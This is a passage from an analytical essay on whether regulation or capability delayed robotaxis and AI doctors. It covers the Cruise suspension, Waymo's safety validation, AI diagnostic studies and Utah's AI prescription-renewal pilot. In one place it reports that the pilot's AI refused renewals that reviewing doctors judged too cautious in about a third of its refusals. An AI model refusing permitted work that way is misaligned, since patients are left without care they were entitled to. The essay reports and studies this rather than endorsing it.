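Cruise is the clearest case of regulators giving a company permission before its cars were ready. In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were a danger to the public and that the company had misrepresented how safe they were. General Motors, which owned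 Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

By September 2023, crash data already suggested a difference between Cruise and Waymo that a count of their permits would not have shown. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared early reports from San Francisco, covering about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and found that Cruise's cars had crashed more often per mile. Those distances were too short to reveal much about serious injuries, because on Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco are in a serious crash about once in 2.5 million miles.

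The suspension is therefore a poor example of institutional lag. Regulators took a car off the road after it did something an attentive human driver would almost certainly not have done. The disclosure problem makes the suspension harder to classify, because the department was penalizing the company for its own conduct as well as for the car's driving. But both affected whether anyone could trust the evidence that the car was safe.

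### How many miles are enough

Part of the delay in Arizona and Texas was validation time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how long it might last in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, with a death rate *r* of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance that it drives *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as people, a researcher needs enough miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5%:

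*m* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. At its present pace, Waymo covers that distance in about sixteen months, and its total must have passed 275 million miles in the first days of July 2026.

That doesn't complete the test, because the formula assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count these too, though it would be strange to blame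 the robotaxi for either. The same reasoning then requires about 435 million miles with one death, or about 578 million with two. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets, and Waymo has hardly used the first two. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatalities.

Researchers can learn sooner by studying more common events. Waymo's researchers reported a clear reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles in a 2024 study, and Kusano and colleagues had enough data on serious injuries by January 2025. Reconstructing past crashes is even quicker. Waymo simulated its software in place of the human drivers in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation imitates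 other drivers, though, so a regulator might reasonably ask for data from real roads as well.

How long validation takes depends partly on what people will accept as proof. A government that accepted injury data could have been satisfied in 2024, while one that required data on deaths would still be waiting. Limits on fleet size also slow validation, because fewer cars collect fewer miles, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these limits slow the software's improvement too. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing cars when they are slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting until they are much better.

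### Who pays when nobody drives

Insurance claims are a separate check on the crash figures and show whether driverless cars are insurable. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent and there were no bodily-injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% less frequent and bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. An insurer that expects a tenth as many injury claims has little reason to refuse cover, though it may worry about a software fault that affects every car at once.

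Deciding who pays for a robotaxi crash is also fairly simple, because one company usually runs the car and its software. The Washington bill would have made the operator the legal driver, stopped companies from forcing customers into private arbitration, and presumed that the automated system was in control if it had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash. Cruise settled with the woman its car had dragged, reportedly for at least $8 million. That is a large sum for one injury, but General Motors could afford it and kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash.

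Liability is harder to assign for cars that people own. An early version of the Washington bill would have held the developers of their automated systems liable for crashes, but the revised version replaced that section with a study due in 2028. The best-known verdict so far involved a privately owned car with a human driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system reached for a dropped phone and the car killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla, and most of the award was punitive. Etchemendy had worried about juries like this one. Tesla continued to sell cars with driver-assistance software afterward. Liability may well have made other companies more timid, but there is no documented case of it keeping Waymo out of a city that allowed driverless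 taxis.

### Which obstacle mattered when

Until 2020, the main obstacle was that the technology wasn't good enough. Arizona and Texas had opened their roads to self-driving cars and several well-funded companies were trying to build them, but none offered the public a driverless service as Waymo later did. When Etzioni wrote his essay in February 2020, the absence of such cars was therefore good evidence about what machines could do, and the objection from regulation was mostly wrong about self-driving cars.

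From 2020 to 2023, both capability and validation held self-driving cars back. Waymo's cars could drive without a person in part of Phoenix, but they had driven too few miles to prove much about their safety. Cruise had permission to do more than its cars could safely manage. The data don't show clearly how much of the delay in these years came from each obstacle.

The evidence on injuries became strong in 2024 and 2025. After that, the main limits in the open cities were probably the supply of cars, the work of preparing each new area, and remaining problems with weather and freeways. In the closed cities, the law became the main obstacle for the first time, because a car that could have served them now existed.

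In Washington, the institutional delay had reached two to three years by December 2026, depending on whether it is counted from the injury results of 2024 or the serious-injury results of January 2025. It will grow to at least three or four years, because even the failed bill would not have led to paid rides before 2028. In Phoenix, legal bans caused almost none of the delay. For someone watching for a warning about AI, the Phoenix figure is the one to use, because they need only one city where the cars are allowed to run.

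## AI doctors: test results, licences and liability

Medicine had no counterpart to Arizona's opening of its roads to driverless cars until January 2026, when Utah became the first American state with a programme that let an AI system renew prescriptions. If the AI systems were good enough before then, the law could have done much more to hold back AI doctors than it did to hold back robotaxis. Etzioni's AI doctor interviews patients, diagnoses them, chooses treatments and consults colleagues. Most doctors also examine the patient's body. Researchers have tested AI a good deal on diagnosis, less on interviewing and treatment, and hardly at all on consulting colleagues or physical examination.

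### Tests of interviewing, diagnosis and treatment

Google trained a language model called AMIE to hold medical consultations, and its researchers published a trial of the model in *Nature* in 2025. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed to both AMIE and a primary care doctor without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But doctors don't usually interview patients by typing, and the actors had learned their symptoms from a script.

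*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) has since tested AMIE with real patients who came to an academic primary care clinic with urgent concerns. AMIE took their histories and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, even though it had only the text chat and could not see medical records. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can interview patients. A feasibility study can't show how often such a system makes rare, dangerous mistakes, and the researchers called for larger comparisons.

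*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft paper, tested diagnosis on much harder cases. It turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which the participant starts with a short description, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model reveals the findings, and makes up a plausible result if the published case doesn't include one. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who debate the next step. It diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

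The doctors had to work without colleagues or search engines, though any sensible doctor would use such help with these cases. Every patient had an unusual condition, so the exercise can't show how often MAI-DxO would pursue a rare disease in someone with a cold. The simulated panel is the closest the study comes to testing consultation with colleagues, but its members all draw on the same model's knowledge, whereas a real colleague may know something the first doctor doesn't.

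*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics during ordinary care. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which read their notes and warned them of likely mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. A human clinician saw every patient and made every decision, so the study tested AI as an aid to clinicians rather than as a doctor. The tool had been delayed, though not by licences or lawsuits, because an earlier version needed more work so that its warnings came at the right moment and didn't wear clinicians out.

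### Patients using chatbots on their own

An Oxford-led experiment gives the clearest evidence that institutions don't fully explain the gap between test scores and medical practice. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models as advisers did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

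Participants often left out important details, and they did not always recognise the right answer when a model gave it to them. Much of a doctor's skill lies in drawing out facts that the patient doesn't know are important. The models in this experiment lacked that skill, and regulation was not the cause. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with simulated patients, who did better than the human participants, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulations is likely to overrate it.

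The three models are now more than two years old, and AMIE's results suggest that training can improve how a model interviews patients. Still, the 94.9% was not proof that an AI doctor was ready in 2025 and lacked only a licence.

### Licences, devices, prescriptions, lawsuits and payment

An AI system that passed all these tests would still face legal and financial obstacles, which differ somewhat between the United States and Britain.

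Software can't qualify for a medical licence in the United States or Britain, however well it performs, because both countries license people. American state medical boards require a medical degree and supervised training, and a British doctor must be on the General Medical Council's register. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills that would license autonomous AI providers and require audits of them, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

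Software can also count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does so in Britain. American law exempts some software that advises doctors who can check its reasoning. Because the rules depend on the maker's intention, a company that offers a general-purpose assistant can stay outside them even if people ask it about chest pains. An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

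In the United States, only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, and pharmacists generally don't qualify, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* by the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello (2026). Britain lets specially trained nurses and pharmacists prescribe, but there too a prescriber must be a person. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. It has not left committee, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

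A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to show that the care fell below what a competent doctor would have given. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, argues in Medical Economics' *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?* that the law has no framework for suing a machine. The patient might sue the doctor who relied on it or the company that made it. Insurers are still willing to cover doctors who use AI. The Doctors Company's chief operating officer told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no exclusion for AI in October 2025 and that some competitors were introducing special cover. In Britain, state schemes cover most negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS). Many doctors get cover for other work from bodies such as Medical Protection, which introduced an underwriting policy for AI and robotics in December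 2025 (*New policy*).

Payment is the last obstacle. American insurers pay for listed services, and a doctor who renews a prescription by email usually earns nothing for it, as Mello points out. Software that takes over the task saves the doctor time, but insurers don't automatically pay its maker. In Britain, where taxes fund most care, the maker has to persuade the NHS to buy the software.

Software that works under a doctor avoids most of these problems, since the doctor holds the licence, signs the prescription and is responsible for mistakes. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for the medical board, lists note-taking during visits and evidence searches for doctors among the benefits already available.

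### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah removed several of the obstacles for one narrow task, renewing prescriptions. In October 2025, Doctronic, which offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors, signed an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). For 12 months, with one possible extension, the division would not penalise Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions, or doctors merely because their names appeared on renewals for patients they had never dealt with. The agreement did not change federal law. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

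The patient proves who they are and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a treatment plan, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, so the service can operate before insurers cover it.

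Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review decisions after the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Dinsmore, a law firm, gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would take much longer to reach.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The board's chair, Alan Smith, argued on medical grounds that a patient on blood thinners may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. A director at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical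 AI, attributed such opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears, but the critics had found real weaknesses in the design. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the AI office proposed adding screening questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners and removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The AI office also considered requiring Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record, but decided only to encourage it, partly because pharmacists and telehealth services often renew prescriptions without one. In this case officials chose not to hold a machine to a higher standard than people. They conceded, however, that missing records matter most in the care of long-term illness, which is the kind of care the pilot is meant to provide.

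Doctronic's service opened even though its liability was unsettled. The agreement preserved every patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service conflicted with it, stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Mello told Marketplace, for *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts haven't settled whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

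Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28%, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

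Most renewals are routine, so 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Out of 100 requests, the AI renews 72, and doctors agree with about 66 of those decisions. It refers the other 28, and doctors agree with about 19, for a total of 85. They thought the AI was too cautious about the remaining 9 referrals. If they would have renewed those prescriptions, renewing every request would have matched their decisions about 74 times, and the AI's judgement adds only about 11 agreements per 100 requests. Utah officials note that the reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but the reviewers work for Doctronic. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

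After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the AI office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page also mentions potential vulnerabilities that outside testers found when they tried to misuse the system. Mello had expected the pilot to become autonomous quickly, but seven months in, doctors were still checking every renewal, so it was not yet deployment in the strict sense. The remaining delay was due to validation rather than the law.

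Utah has since let a second company, Legion Health, renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and in October it approved the first pilot in which AI writes initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's system will prescribe for acne from $4.99 a month, with three stages of review by doctors, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The state was considering about 40 more proposals.

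### An authorised test that few clinics use

Eye screening is an example of what can happen after regulators approve a medical AI. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and determines whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. In the trial that supported the authorisation, which analysed 819 patients at primary care sites, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. Its maker took out malpractice insurance, and American insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021.

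Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for this kind of screening between 2018 and mid-2023, though around 38 million Americans have diabetes. A clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit the test into a visit, for a modest fee. A patient with a positive result still has to see an eye specialist. These practical obstacles probably explain more of the slow uptake than law or distrust does.

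The case supports the general claim that deployment can trail capability by years, but it doesn't fit the objection from regulation and liability very well. The capability was visible in FDA authorisations in 2018 but easy to miss in patient counts.

### Advice without a licence

People don't need a regulator's permission to ask a chatbot about a rash. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions, about 70% of them outside clinic hours, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. No human checks each answer, so AI medical advice is already widely deployed. But the chatbot can't order a blood test or issue a prescription, and the user decides what to do, so it doesn't count as an AI doctor.

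Such use also doesn't show that the advice is good. No regulator or insurer has to approve a general chatbot before it answers a medical question, and people in the Oxford experiment did no better with a chatbot than without one. The 40 million daily users do weaken one part of the objection, because public distrust can't be what keeps AI out of medicine if so many people already consult it.

### A stronger case than driving, with weaker evidence

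The objection from regulation is stronger for prescribing than it ever was for cars. Arizona let companies run self-driving cars on its roads, but before 2026 an American company with a good enough prescribing system had nowhere comparable to use it. The absence of such systems was therefore almost no evidence about what AI could do.

That argument doesn't establish that the capability existed, and this is hard to check in medicine. Waymo can count crashes per mile and compare them with police records, but doctors' mistakes often go unrecorded, their effects may take months to appear, and doctors disagree about what the right decision was. In Doctronic's own study of 500 telehealth visits, the AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. When experts reviewed the mismatches, they preferred the AI's answer in 36% of them, all of which would count as AI errors if accuracy were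 measured only by agreement with the doctor.

The sample is also small. If doctors found no dangerous decision among the first 250 patients in Utah, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one patient in 83, by the same reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a dangerous decision. That result would cover only renewals, which are among the simplest things a doctor does.

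Licensing law worsens the shortage of evidence, because a system that isn't allowed to treat patients can't build a record of treating them. But the law doesn't forbid trials in which the AI decides and a doctor checks, much as self-driving cars once carried safety drivers. AMIE's clinic study needed no change in licensing law. Researchers could run larger studies of the same kind, covering many illnesses and including physical examinations, and until they do, nobody can say whether Etzioni's AI doctor exists.
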